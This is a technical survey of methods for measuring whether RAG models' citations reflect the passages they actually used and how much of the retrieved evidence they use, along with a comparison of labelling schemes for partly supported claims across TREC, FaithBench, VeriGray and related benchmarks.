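In some systems, the citations can't show which documents the model used. Wallat and colleagues describe one design in which the model writes an answer without any documents, and a separate step then looks for passages that support it. In another, the model sees retrieved passages while it writes, but the citations come from a second, independent search. The model may well have used the passages it saw, but the citations would match those passages only by coincidence. Wallat and colleagues call both kinds of citation unfaithful by design. Many systems instead have the model write its citations along with the answer. Those citations could reflect what the model used, but they aren't guaranteed to.

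Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG. They took a short phrase that the model had written and cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The bare phrase adds no evidence, so the model has no good reason to cite the altered passage for it. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

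Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited the article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt. When they planted words in relevant but uncited passages, the model switched its citation to them in about 14% of cases on one set of Wikipedia questions, 15% on another, and 9% and 3% on two further datasets.

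The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that the model already cited, so without planting, 100% of them had a citation somewhere in the answer. After planting, the figure was 79% to 90%, which is therefore not strong evidence of post-rationalisation. When they counted only citations attached to the relevant claim, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

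They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None of the agents followed the planted words measurably less often than the original model, and one followed them slightly more often on one dataset. This is unsurprising because the reward didn't depend on which passage an agent cited.

Khan and Bhuyan point out that the model may cite the altered passage because it is following the prompt, which tells it to answer from the passages, and the planted words really are in that one. The test also checks the citation rather than the answer. In the Joker example, the model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times and attached the wrong number. A citation that moves is therefore a poor record of which passage the model used, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from memory.

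van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model for the source of its citations. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other, to find out which ones made the model more likely to start a citation. A match between a name in the question and the same name in the document had a strong effect. The model's internal representation at the point where it wrote the answer was not among the most decisive factors, as one might have expected if the citation depended on how the model found the answer. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that produces a citation can run alongside the one that produces the answer.

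They also argue that nobody can tell from a model's input and output alone whether it used the documents. That is true of a single answer, as the two supported cases in the table show, but an evaluator can also change the input and see whether the output changes. Most measures of context utilisation do this in some form.

### Overlap between the passages and the answer

The simplest measure changes nothing. RAGChecker, the evaluation framework from Ru and colleagues, starts from a reference answer and finds which of its claims the retrieved passages entail. Context utilisation is the share of those claims that also appear in the model's answer. If $c_i^{(gt)}$ are the claims in the reference answer, $m$ is the model's answer and $\in$ again means "is entailed by", then

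$$\text{Context utilisation} = \frac{\left|\{c_i^{(gt)} \mid c_i^{(gt)} \in \{\text{chunk}_j\} \text{ and } c_i^{(gt)} \in m\}\right|}{\left|\{c_i^{(gt)} \mid c_i^{(gt)} \in \{\text{chunk}_j\}\}\right|}$$

Suppose the reference answer about the Forth Bridge contains four claims that the passages support: it is a railway bridge, it opened in 1890, construction began in 1882, and construction employed more than 4,000 men. If the model writes only "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890", that answer has a context utilisation of 0.25, even though its faithfulness is 1.

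In the eight systems that Ru and colleagues tested in 2024, the retrieved passages supported between 88% and 96% of the claims in the answers (faithfulness), but the answers included between 55% and 61% of the relevant facts in those passages (context utilisation). A prompt that asked for fuller use of the passages, among other things, raised context utilisation from 59% to 64%. It also raised the share of claims that were wrong but that the passages supported, from 35% to 38%.

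This kind of measure is good at finding omissions. But as *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) points out, it can't show that the passages caused anything to appear in the answer, because the model may have produced the same claims from memory. A model that ignored the passages but already knew all four facts about the Forth Bridge could score 1.

### Answers with and without evidence

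A more direct approach is to ask the same question twice, with and without the passages, and measure the difference. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with a fact-checking task. The model had to label a claim $C$ "True", "False" or "None", first alone and then with a piece of evidence $E$. For each label $t$, they compared the probabilities that the model gave it:

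$$\Delta P(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(t \mid C,E) - P(t \mid C)}{1 - P(t \mid C)} & \text{if the probability rises or stays the same} \\[2ex] \dfrac{P(t \mid C,E) - P(t \mid C)}{P(t \mid C)} & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

The denominator is the largest possible rise or fall. Their score, ACU (accumulated context usage), is the average of $\Delta P$ over the three labels, with the sign reversed for the two labels that don't fit the evidence. It runs from −1 to 1.

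Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.6, "False" 0.3 and "None" 0.1. When it is given evidence that refutes the claim, the probabilities become 0.15, 0.8 and 0.05. "False" rose by 0.5 out of a possible 0.7, or 0.71 of the possible increase. "True" lost 0.75 of its probability and "None" lost 0.5. The ACU is the average of these three changes, $(0.71 + 0.75 + 0.5)/3 \approx 0.65$. A negative score means the model moved away from the evidence, which Hagström and colleagues call context-repulsion.

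Many earlier experiments of this kind used invented evidence. CounterFact, for example, fills sentence templates with altered facts, and ConflictQA contains passages that a language model wrote to contradict what another model believed. Hagström and colleagues built the DRUID dataset from 1,329 claims that fact-checking organisations had examined. They collected evidence for each claim through Google and Bing, and annotators judged whether it supported or refuted the claim. Half of the retrieved evidence was insufficient to settle the claim or took no clear position on it, which made DRUID less clear-cut than the synthetic datasets.

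The evidence in DRUID also conflicted less often with the models' own verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B's verdict conflicted with 97% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and 71% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA, compared with 58% of the supporting evidence in DRUID. On the synthetic datasets, Llama and the other model tested, Pythia 6.9B, followed supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, and they often moved away from refuting evidence, an effect called context-repulsion. On DRUID they followed supporting evidence less, but context-repulsion was rare. The synthetic tests had therefore exaggerated both how readily models follow evidence and how strongly they move away from it.

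On DRUID, no single property of the evidence text predicted well whether the models would use it. They were not much more likely to use evidence that closely resembled the claim, although similarity had mattered on ConflictQA. Both models were more likely to follow refuting evidence if it came from a fact-checking site, perhaps because such articles discuss the claim directly and give several arguments. These are correlations from two small, older models, so the contrast between real and synthetic evidence is more likely to hold for current systems than the particular scores.

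A comparison of two conditions also leaves out how much the evidence could have helped. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, therefore tests each model in four conditions: with no evidence, with the full set of documents, with a few retrieved passages, and with only the passages that annotators marked as necessary, which he calls oracle evidence. If $S$ is the model's average score in a condition, the share of the possible benefit that it obtains in condition $c$ is

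$$\text{ONCU}(c) = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{no}}}$$

ONCU stands for oracle-reference normalized context utilization. Suppose two models both score 0.6 with retrieved passages and 0.8 with oracle evidence. If one scores 0.1 with no evidence, its ONCU is $0.5/0.7 \approx 0.71$. If the other scores 0.5 with no evidence, its ONCU is $0.1/0.3 \approx 0.33$. Both models get the same score in an ordinary test, but the passages helped the first one far more.

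Xia's main results come from three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. One of his tests uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one passage. With no evidence, the models scored between 0.24 and 0.30 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. With the full documents, they scored between 0.67 and 0.73. The models therefore achieved between a third and a little under half of their full score without the documents.

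The four conditions also help to separate poor searching from poor reading. On HotpotQA, the models did worse with three retrieved passages than with the full documents, probably because the search had missed some of the necessary facts. On artificial documents, they did better with the retrieved passages. The search nearly always found the evidence, but the models had trouble using it in a long text. With the full document, Qwen2.5-14B got almost all of the possible benefit when the text was about 4,000 tokens long, but only 16% at 32,000.

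ONCU is meaningless when a model does no better with oracle evidence than with no evidence, because the denominator is then zero or negative. On HotpotQA this ruled out 9 or 10 of the 38 groups into which Xia had sorted the questions. All the excluded groups contained comparison questions, on which the models already did well without evidence. Xia also stresses that the protocol measures behaviour in each condition and doesn't identify what caused a particular answer. If a model could answer a question from memory, its correct answer with the passages may have come from the passages or from memory.

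### Removing one piece of evidence

An evaluator can find out which parts of the evidence mattered by removing them one at a time. Shomee and colleagues do this in SCORE, an evaluation framework that also scores how specific an answer is. They tested answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 to 1,412 questions about natural hazards and infrastructure. For each question, a language model turned the five retrieved abstracts into a list of separate claims. The method then estimates a model's confidence in the same answer with and without each claim.

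Confidence here is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of the answer. For an answer $a$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and an input $X$,

$$f(a \mid X) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before $y_t$. If $q$ is the question, the absolute and relative drops from leaving out claim $c_i$ are

$$\Delta_i = f(a \mid q \cup C) - f(a \mid q \cup C \setminus \{c_i\}), \qquad \delta_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{f(a \mid q \cup C)}$$

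Context utilisation is the drop in the model's confidence when a claim is removed, averaged over all the claims. A negative drop means the model was more confident without the claim, which suggests the claim was a distraction.

The average relative drop was between 1.3% and 1.7%, depending on which model wrote the answers and which one computed the probabilities. The largest values were between 6% and 10%. Drops this small can occur even when an answer depends heavily on the evidence. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and removing a claim cuts the probability of the one token that states a date from 0.5 to 0.1, with no effect on the others. Confidence is then multiplied by $0.2^{1/100} \approx 0.984$, a drop of 1.6%. In a three-token answer, the same change would lower confidence by 42%. Averaging over all the source claims lowers the score further, because many of them may be irrelevant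 to the answer.

Another difficulty is that GPT-4o and Gemini don't give outsiders the probabilities the method needs, so Shomee and colleagues feed each finished answer to a small open model and record the probability it assigns to each token. The results depend on which small model they use. Scores from a Llama model and two Qwen models correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.87. Scores from a Gemma model and a Ministral model had almost no correlation with those three, between −0.10 and 0.06.

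Shomee and colleagues preferred Llama and Qwen because their confidence was more consistent. The claims summarize the abstracts, so a suitable stand-in should be about as confident in an answer whether it is given the claims or the abstracts. The two confidences correlated at 0.83 or more for Llama and Qwen, but at no more than 0.17 for Gemma and Ministral. Even so, a perfectly consistent stand-in hasn't learned the same facts as the model that wrote the answer. If GPT-4o wrote a fact from its training that a small Llama model never learned, removing the fact from the evidence will lower Llama's confidence, and GPT-4o will appear to have taken the fact from the evidence.

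The human evaluation doesn't show whether the metric measures use of the sources. Two annotators rated each of 50 answers from 1 to 10 for whether the model had used the retrieved sources. The rank correlation was 0.35 between the annotators and 0.43 between the annotators and the metric. A rank correlation is 1 if two sets of scores put the answers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Shomee and colleagues conclude that the metric is a reasonable substitute for human judgement. But annotators see only the sources and the finished answer, so they can judge whether the two agree, not whether the model took the answer from the sources.

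### When two passages state the same fact

Removal also fails when the evidence is redundant. Suppose passage A and passage B both state that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, and the model takes the date from A. The invented numbers below are for a model that doesn't know the date well.

| Evidence in the prompt | Confidence in "1890" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | – |
| B only | 0.9 | 0 |
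| A only | 0.9 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When two passages give the same date, removing either one doesn't change the answer, because the model can get the date from the other. Leave-one-out therefore scores both passages zero, even though the answer depended on the date being in at least one of them.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens in long documents with charts and tables, where the text often repeats a figure from a chart. In one benchmark, about 20% of questions had a second copy of a necessary fact outside the location annotators had marked, compared with 28% in another. They then hid parts of the evidence for questions that a model had answered correctly from documents with such copies. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the answers stayed correct when only the marked location was hidden but became wrong when all known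 copies were hidden. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 53% of its questions correctly with every known copy hidden, so some answers must have come from memory, guesswork or evidence that the annotators had missed.

A natural remedy is to remove similar pieces of evidence together, as *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) proposes. In the example above, this gives the correct drop of 0.6 for the pair. SCORE reduces the problem by merging repeated statements into one claim before it removes anything. But a fact can also follow from a claim that looks different, such as a statement that the bridge celebrated its centenary in 1990.

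Another remedy is to use Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a result among the players who contributed to it. It adds the passages in every possible order and averages each one's effect. In the example, the passage that comes first raises confidence by 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.3. This is better than zero, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra passage, from 32 for five to more than a million for 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, notes that exact computation is feasible only for a few documents. One step of its method also assumes that documents are independent, which it calls unrealistic for documents that answer the same question.

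Neither remedy shows that the model took the date from A rather than B. Yuan and colleagues distinguish between whether a particular passage was necessary, whether the answer depended on the fact, and which copy of the fact the model read. Hiding one passage tests whether it was necessary, and hiding every passage that states the fact tests whether the answer depended on it. Hiding passages cannot show which copy the model read.

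The model's memory is another possible source of the answer, and an evaluator can't remove it. If the model had known the date well, its confidence might have stayed at 0.9 without either passage, even if it had copied the date from A.

### Changing a fact in the passages

One way round this problem is to make the passages contradict the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages. They replace every copy in the passages with a false value and ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages, and if it repeats the original, it relied on memory. Replacing every copy ensures that the model can't find the original value in a redundant passage.

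In five Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Among the Qwen models, the share tended to rise with size, reaching 13.3% in the largest. In the four largest of the six models, 89% to 100% of claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. These models are small by current standards, and the method works only on answers that contain a value an evaluator can swap.

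The measured share of answers from memory also depends on how implausible the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model may use a plausible date from a passage but not an absurd one, so the change itself probably causes some of the answers from memory, and the same model might have used the passage in the original run. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer gave the false date, added the one from memory, and noted that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as using the passages, but human annotators usually attributed them to memory.

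Abbas and colleagues also tested whether automatic entailment checks could pick out the claims that came from memory, and found that the checks did no better than chance. They argue that this happens because a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary answers, where the passage does support the claim, but it fits this test less well because the altered passages no longer contained the original date. A good entailment check should have rejected every claim that repeated that date, so the result also reflects the weakness of the four entailment models they used.

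Other methods did better, but not well enough to rely on. Abbas and colleagues compare them by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Chance is 0.5. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the passages scored about 0.7 when averaged over the sentence, and 0.79 when measured only at the disputed value. That gain fits the earlier calculation, in which a decisive change to one token was barely detectable in a long answer.

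The method's predictions depended mostly on how confident the model was before it saw any passages. The method therefore detects what the model already knew, which doesn't establish where an answer came from, because a model that knows a date can still copy it from a passage. False alarms are also a problem because claims from memory are fairly rare. Suppose that 8 of 100 claims come from memory, and a detector catches 6 of them but also flags 20 of the other 92. Only 6 of its 26 warnings would be right.

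## What should count as partial support?

The TREC track gives a partly supported sentence half credit, but annotators use that label for several different problems. A sentence may state two facts when the source contains only one. The source may support only a weaker version of the claim. Connecting the source to the claim may require outside knowledge. The sentence may have two meanings, or the evidence may be spread across two passages when the annotator has read only one. An evaluator's response to a partial verdict should depend on which of these problems caused it.

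### What the label covers

Partial support is easiest to judge in compound sentences. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for the most humid place in Australia. The model answers that it is Macquarie Island, which lies in the Southern Ocean off the coast of Tasmania. The cited page supports the part about humidity but doesn't give the island's location. If an evaluator splits the sentence into these two claims, the first is supported and the second is unsupported, so neither needs a partial verdict.

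It isn't always obvious which part of a partly supported sentence lacks support. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) illustrate partial support with a sentence saying that events such as Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonate, though racial inequality and representation remain concerns. The cited passage names Robinson as an example of integration in baseball and mentions football's struggle "to this day" with racism. It therefore backs something in both halves of the sentence, and the label doesn't record what the assessor found missing.

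In other cases the source supports only a weaker claim. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking peer reviewers' statements about papers, gives an example in one of its label definitions: a reviewer writes that a method outperforms all baselines when the paper shows that it outperforms most of them. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether scholarly papers represent their cited sources correctly. Its definition of partial support mainly covers claims that have some basis in the cited paper but generalise too far, apply the finding outside its scope or overstate its strength.

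Overstated claims differ, however, in whether the source contradicts them. If a paper reports that a method beats most baselines but not all, it contradicts the claim that the method outperforms all baselines. In an example from *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), the transcript of a city council meeting records that a motion carried, and a summary states that the council approved it unanimously. The transcript neither confirms nor rules out a unanimous vote. An evaluator who calls both claims partly supported fails to distinguish a refuted claim from an unresolved one.

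When the link between source and claim needs outside knowledge, the verdict depends on what the annotator knows. In the earlier Jack Nicklaus example, the article reports six green jackets, and the summary reports six wins in the Masters. A less obvious example comes from the annotation guidelines in *MedCite* (2025), a study of citations in medical answers, where a citation may qualify as partial support if the article discusses a class of treatments and the answer names one treatment in that class. Suppose the article states that beta blockers lower blood pressure, and the answer states that metoprolol does. The annotator can easily look up whether metoprolol is a beta blocker, but also has to judge the strength of the claim by deciding whether the article's statement applies to every beta blocker or only to beta blockers in general.

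A sentence can also be supported on one reading and unsupported on another. Ding and colleagues discuss an article about a chemical plant in the Chinese city of Zhangzhou, which was originally planned for Xiamen. An angry public reaction in 2007 led the local government to move it somewhere more remote. A summary states that the plant was "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move, because the article never dates the move. More evidence about the plant might support both readings, but it wouldn't show which one the writer meant.

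Finally, a sentence can be judged partly supported because assessors read only some of the passages it cites. In the TREC study by Thakur and colleagues, one answer states that Taylor Swift's relationship with John Mayer suffered because he was 11 years older and had a reputation as a playboy, and that she felt taken advantage of. The sentence cites three passages, but the assessors read only the first. That passage gives the age difference and calls Mayer a playboy, but it doesn't describe how the relationship went, so both the human assessor and the automatic judge gave partial support. Another sentence in the study cites a magazine article reporting that the age gap strained the relationship and that Swift felt Mayer had taken advantage of her naivety. Together, the two passages support everything except the claim that Mayer's reputation contributed to the strain.

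Guidelines differ on whether to combine evidence. *MedCite* tells annotators to judge each citation alone, while *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* tells the judge to take the selected sentences together. Judging citations one at a time is reasonable if the aim is to find useless ones. But if two citations each support a different half of a sentence, both are rated as partial support, even though a reader can verify the whole sentence from the two together.

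### How label schemes sort these cases

The simplest scheme has two labels, supported and not supported. Under the usual strict rule, a sentence is supported only if the source backs all of it, so the sentences about Macquarie Island and the unanimous vote fail. The sentences about the green jackets and the plant pass with some annotators and fail with others, but the label doesn't record the doubt.

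TREC's RAG track used the same three labels (full, partial and no support) in 2024 and 2025. No support means that the cited passage "is completely irrelevant and does not support any part". This definition doesn't cover a relevant passage that contradicts the answer. Suppose an answer states only that the Forth Bridge opened in 1882 and cites a passage that gives 1890. The passage is relevant but doesn't support the date, so strictly no label fits. Assessors presumably choose "no support", since the scale has no label for contradictions.

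Other schemes deal with contradictions explicitly but disagree about the result. Suppose an answer says "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890, after construction began in 1879", and the passages confirm the opening date but say construction began in 1882. Zhang and colleagues count a sentence as partly supported if the citation backs some details and contradicts others, so this one gets a partial verdict. In the scheme used by He and colleagues, six labels are ranked by severity and annotators assign the most serious one that applies. A wrongly reported value is a major error and partial support is a minor one, so the wrong starting date makes the whole sentence a major error. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* uses a scale from −1 to 1 that separates missing evidence from contradiction. A claim gets a positive score below 1 if evidence is missing but no part is likely to be false, and a negative score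 above −1 if the claim must be false but parts of it are likely true.

Finer labels needn't make annotators less consistent. In a study by He and colleagues, three information scientists labeled 1,444 citations after several rounds of practice, during which the guidelines were revised to clarify borderline cases. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.748 with all six labels and 0.752 after the labels were merged into accurate, minor error and major error. But four of the six labels are kinds of major error, so the comparison provides little evidence about dividing partial support more finely.

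FaithBench, a 2025 collection of annotated summaries, instead sorts unsupported content partly by how a reader would feel about it. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), annotators label content "Unwanted" if the article contradicts it or doesn't support it, "Benign" if the article lacks it but world knowledge supports it, and "Questionable" if the classification is unclear. The benign label has practical appeal. Someone who reads that Macquarie Island is in the Southern Ocean will probably welcome the detail, and an evaluator may not want to count it alongside invented claims.

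These labels are difficult to apply. FaithBench's full definition of "Benign" includes content that logical reasoning supports, but content that follows logically from the article isn't a hallucination. "Questionable" covers cases where the classification may depend on whom you ask. This label records the disagreement but not its cause, which might be an ambiguous sentence, an obscure fact or a careless annotator.

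Ding and colleagues examined some of FaithBench's labels and considered several wrong. One article refers to the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. All the annotators accepted the summary as consistent, although the year comes from outside the article. Another article reports that golfers made five holes-in-one in a single day, equalling a record from 2002. The summary credits the record to Camilo Villegas, who made two of the five. One of four annotators called this benign and two called it questionable, but the summary is wrong about whose record it was.

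Not all of these corrections are convincing, and people can disagree about whether a sentence is ambiguous. In a third article, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changes this to Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators all labelled the change unwanted, but Ding and colleagues relabel it ambiguous because the verdict depends on what "its" refers to. Most readers would surely take "its" to mean Turkey's, and on that reading the original label was right.

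### VeriGray's decision tree

In October 2025 Ding and colleagues proposed defining the borderline labels by logic instead of by readers' reactions. They used this scheme to build VeriGray, a set of 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. Let $D$ be the document, $s$ the sentence and $E$ world knowledge from outside the document. Knowledge of the language counts as part of $D$, as before, and $E \cup D$ means the document and outside knowledge together.

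| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | $D \models s$, and every event, relation or state in $s$ has an equivalent in $D$ | A summary repeats that investigators opened a jet's "black box" in Moscow on Friday. |
| Implicitly-Supported | $D \models s$, but $s$ is not explicitly supported | A summary notes that this is not the first championship awarded without bidding. The article mentions an earlier one. |
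| Out-Dependent | $D \not\models s$, but $E \cup D \models s$ | Nicklaus won the Masters six times. The article mentions only green jackets. |
| Fabricated | $D \not\models s$, $D \not\models \neg s$ and $E \cup D \not\models s$ | Villegas equalled a record with his two holes-in-one. |
| Contradicting | $D \models \neg s$ | A summary credits Conor McGregor with an eighth title defence that the article gives to his opponent. |
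| Ambiguous | Different readings lead to different labels | The plant was relocated due to protests in 2007. |

Annotators work through these conditions as a decision tree. They first set aside sentences that state no fact, such as an offer to tell the user more. They then decide whether the document alone supports the sentence. If it doesn't, they look for a contradiction and search the web for outside knowledge that would fill the gap in support. To label a sentence Out-Dependent, they must give the URL of a reliable page, such as a Wikipedia article. If a sentence has more than one plausible reading, they go through the tree for each reading and keep all the resulting labels.

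VeriGray has no label for partial support. A document entails a sentence with two parts only if it entails both, which in symbols is

$$D \models a \land b \quad \text{if and only if} \quad D \models a \text{ and } D \models b$$

A half-supported sentence therefore gets its label from the unsupported half. The sentence about Macquarie Island is Out-Dependent if a reliable page confirms the location, and Fabricated if none does. Ding and colleagues also instruct automatic judges to allow a sentence to be weaker or less certain than the document, but to consider the label Fabricated if any part is stronger or more certain.

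The table below applies four schemes' definitions to five of the cases. It assumes that an outside source confirms Macquarie Island's location and that none confirms the council's unanimous vote. The last sentence cites both Forth Bridge passages, one for each date.

| Sentence | Supported or not | TREC | FaithBench | VeriGray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie Island is the most humid place and lies in the Southern Ocean. | Not supported | Partial | Benign | Out-Dependent |
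| The council approved the motion unanimously. | Not supported | Partial | Unwanted | Fabricated |
| Nicklaus won the Masters six times. | Depends on the annotator | Depends on the annotator | Benign | Out-Dependent |
| The plant was relocated due to protests in 2007. | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading | Questionable | Ambiguous |
| The Forth Bridge opened less than ten years after construction began. | Supported | Not full, if only the first passage counts | Consistent | Implicitly-Supported |

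VeriGray's definitions separate the cases better than the other schemes do, but Out-Dependent is broader than the golf example suggests. "John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge" also meets the condition, since outside knowledge entails it. The golf article gives evidence of six victories, which the reader needs only one outside fact to interpret, whereas the two bridge passages contain no evidence about the designers. To separate these cases, an annotator would have to write down the linking fact (the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket) and check that the document supplies the remaining evidence. Requiring that outside knowledge alone not entail the sentence wouldn't be enough, because Nicklaus's victories are also on public record.

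Ding and colleagues assume that the document and world knowledge don't contradict each other. This assumption fails when the source is wrong, for example if a retrieved passage says the Forth Bridge opened in 1980. In standard logic, contradictory statements together entail everything, so any sentence the passage doesn't support by itself would count as Out-Dependent, however absurd. In practice an annotator would notice the contradiction, but would still need a rule for whether the passage or world knowledge takes precedence.

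The label also depends on how well the annotator searches. A true but obscure statement is labeled Fabricated if nobody finds a page that confirms it. Across VeriGray, about 9% of sentences are Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% are Ambiguous, though the shares differ by model. Borderline sentences may be more common in VeriGray than in ordinary summaries, because its documents come from FaithBench, which chose articles whose summaries often caused automatic detectors to disagree.

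### Ambiguous items in existing benchmarks

Most benchmarks have no label for borderline cases, so their annotators had to label them "supported" or "not supported". To find out how often this happened and whether it affected the results, Seo and colleagues sampled pairs of a document and a statement from 14 benchmarks, including news summaries, RAG answers and scientific claims. A language model first removed the roughly 42% of candidate statements that nobody could check as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". A second filter removed statements that nearly repeated the document's wording. After balancing the two labels and deleting duplicates, they had 1,749 pairs.

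Reading all of these pairs closely would have taken too long, at about four minutes each on average. Seo and colleagues therefore had four language models judge every pair, and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label. Another model then checked whether the reasoning behind the verdicts was complete, coherent and sound, and they kept only reasoning that passed all three tests. This left 344 pairs for people to read.

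Two of the researchers read each of these pairs and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether any point in it was debatable. If both found nothing debatable and judged the reasoning correct, they concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong. If both found nothing debatable but judged the reasoning incorrect, they concluded that the model was wrong. They treated all other pairs as ambiguous, after rechecking many of the disagreements for mistakes. In the first round the two readers agreed on only 52.4% of the pairs, which is low but unsurprising because the pairs were chosen for being contentious.

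Seo and colleagues classified 159 of the 1,749 pairs (9.1%) as ambiguous and 117 (6.7%) as mislabelled. Another 68 were errors by the models. They sorted the ambiguous pairs into four kinds, which covered all but 2.5% of them.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the document is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | The statement names the photographer Terry Richardson, but the document refers only to "Richardson". |
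| Linguistic: a word or sentence is vague or has several meanings | 29.6% | A betting company's spokesperson said that a tweet was a joke and meant no offence. The statement says the company apologised. |
| Knowledge: the link needs facts from outside | 20.1% | The statement says that the Araona language uses the Spanish *ñ*. The document lists a phonetic symbol for the same sound. |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on precision or rounding | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the statement gives "around 198". |

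A pair can be ambiguous in more than one way, so these shares depend on which cause is treated as the main one. In one pair, the article calls Manchester United "United" and the statement calls it "Red Devils". Seo and colleagues filed the pair under knowledge because the annotator has to recognise the nickname, but they note that the context is also unclear. Compound sentences with an unsupported half have no category because they aren't ambiguous under a two-label rule that requires support for everything.

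Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the original benchmarks. They had already filtered out many vague statements and balanced the labels, and they did not inspect the pairs on which all four models agreed with the benchmark. Some of those pairs may also be ambiguous or mislabelled.

They then corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous pairs into a second set, GRAYFACTS. The remaining 1,590 pairs form the cleaned set, CLEARFACTS. They tested several automatic judges on both sets, including MiniCheck 7B, a small model that other researchers had trained to check claims against documents. They scored the judges by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels on a scale from 0 to 100. Each label's F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that match the benchmark) and recall (the share of the benchmark's labels of that kind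 that the judge finds). The table gives the results for six of the nine judges compared, with their ranks in brackets.

| Automatic judge | Before cleaning | CLEARFACTS | GRAYFACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
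| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

Every judge scored higher after the cleaning, but MiniCheck gained 7.8 points while the three judges that overtook it each gained 12 or more. Someone choosing between MiniCheck and o1, a much larger model, would have picked MiniCheck based on the original labels and o1 based on the cleaned ones. The study doesn't separate the effect of removing ambiguous pairs from the effect of correcting wrong labels.

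The cleaning method may also have favoured general language models. People reviewed only pairs where such a model had disagreed with the benchmark, so every corrected label moved towards the verdict of at least one of these models. Seo and colleagues left the four models used to flag pairs out of the ranking to avoid this bias. But o1 and the other general models probably judge pairs in much the same way as those four, while MiniCheck may do so less because it was trained differently. Some of MiniCheck's fall could therefore come from the way the researchers found the errors.

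The GRAYFACTS scores are even harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than o1, although it was much weaker on the clear pairs. Tossing a coin for every pair would give a macro F1 of about 33 or more, whatever the mix of labels, so scores around 10 mean that most judges systematically gave the opposite verdict to the benchmark. In each of the four kinds of pairs, o1 labelled at least 80% as supported. Seo and colleagues suspect that the 14 benchmarks followed slightly different rules for ambiguous cases.

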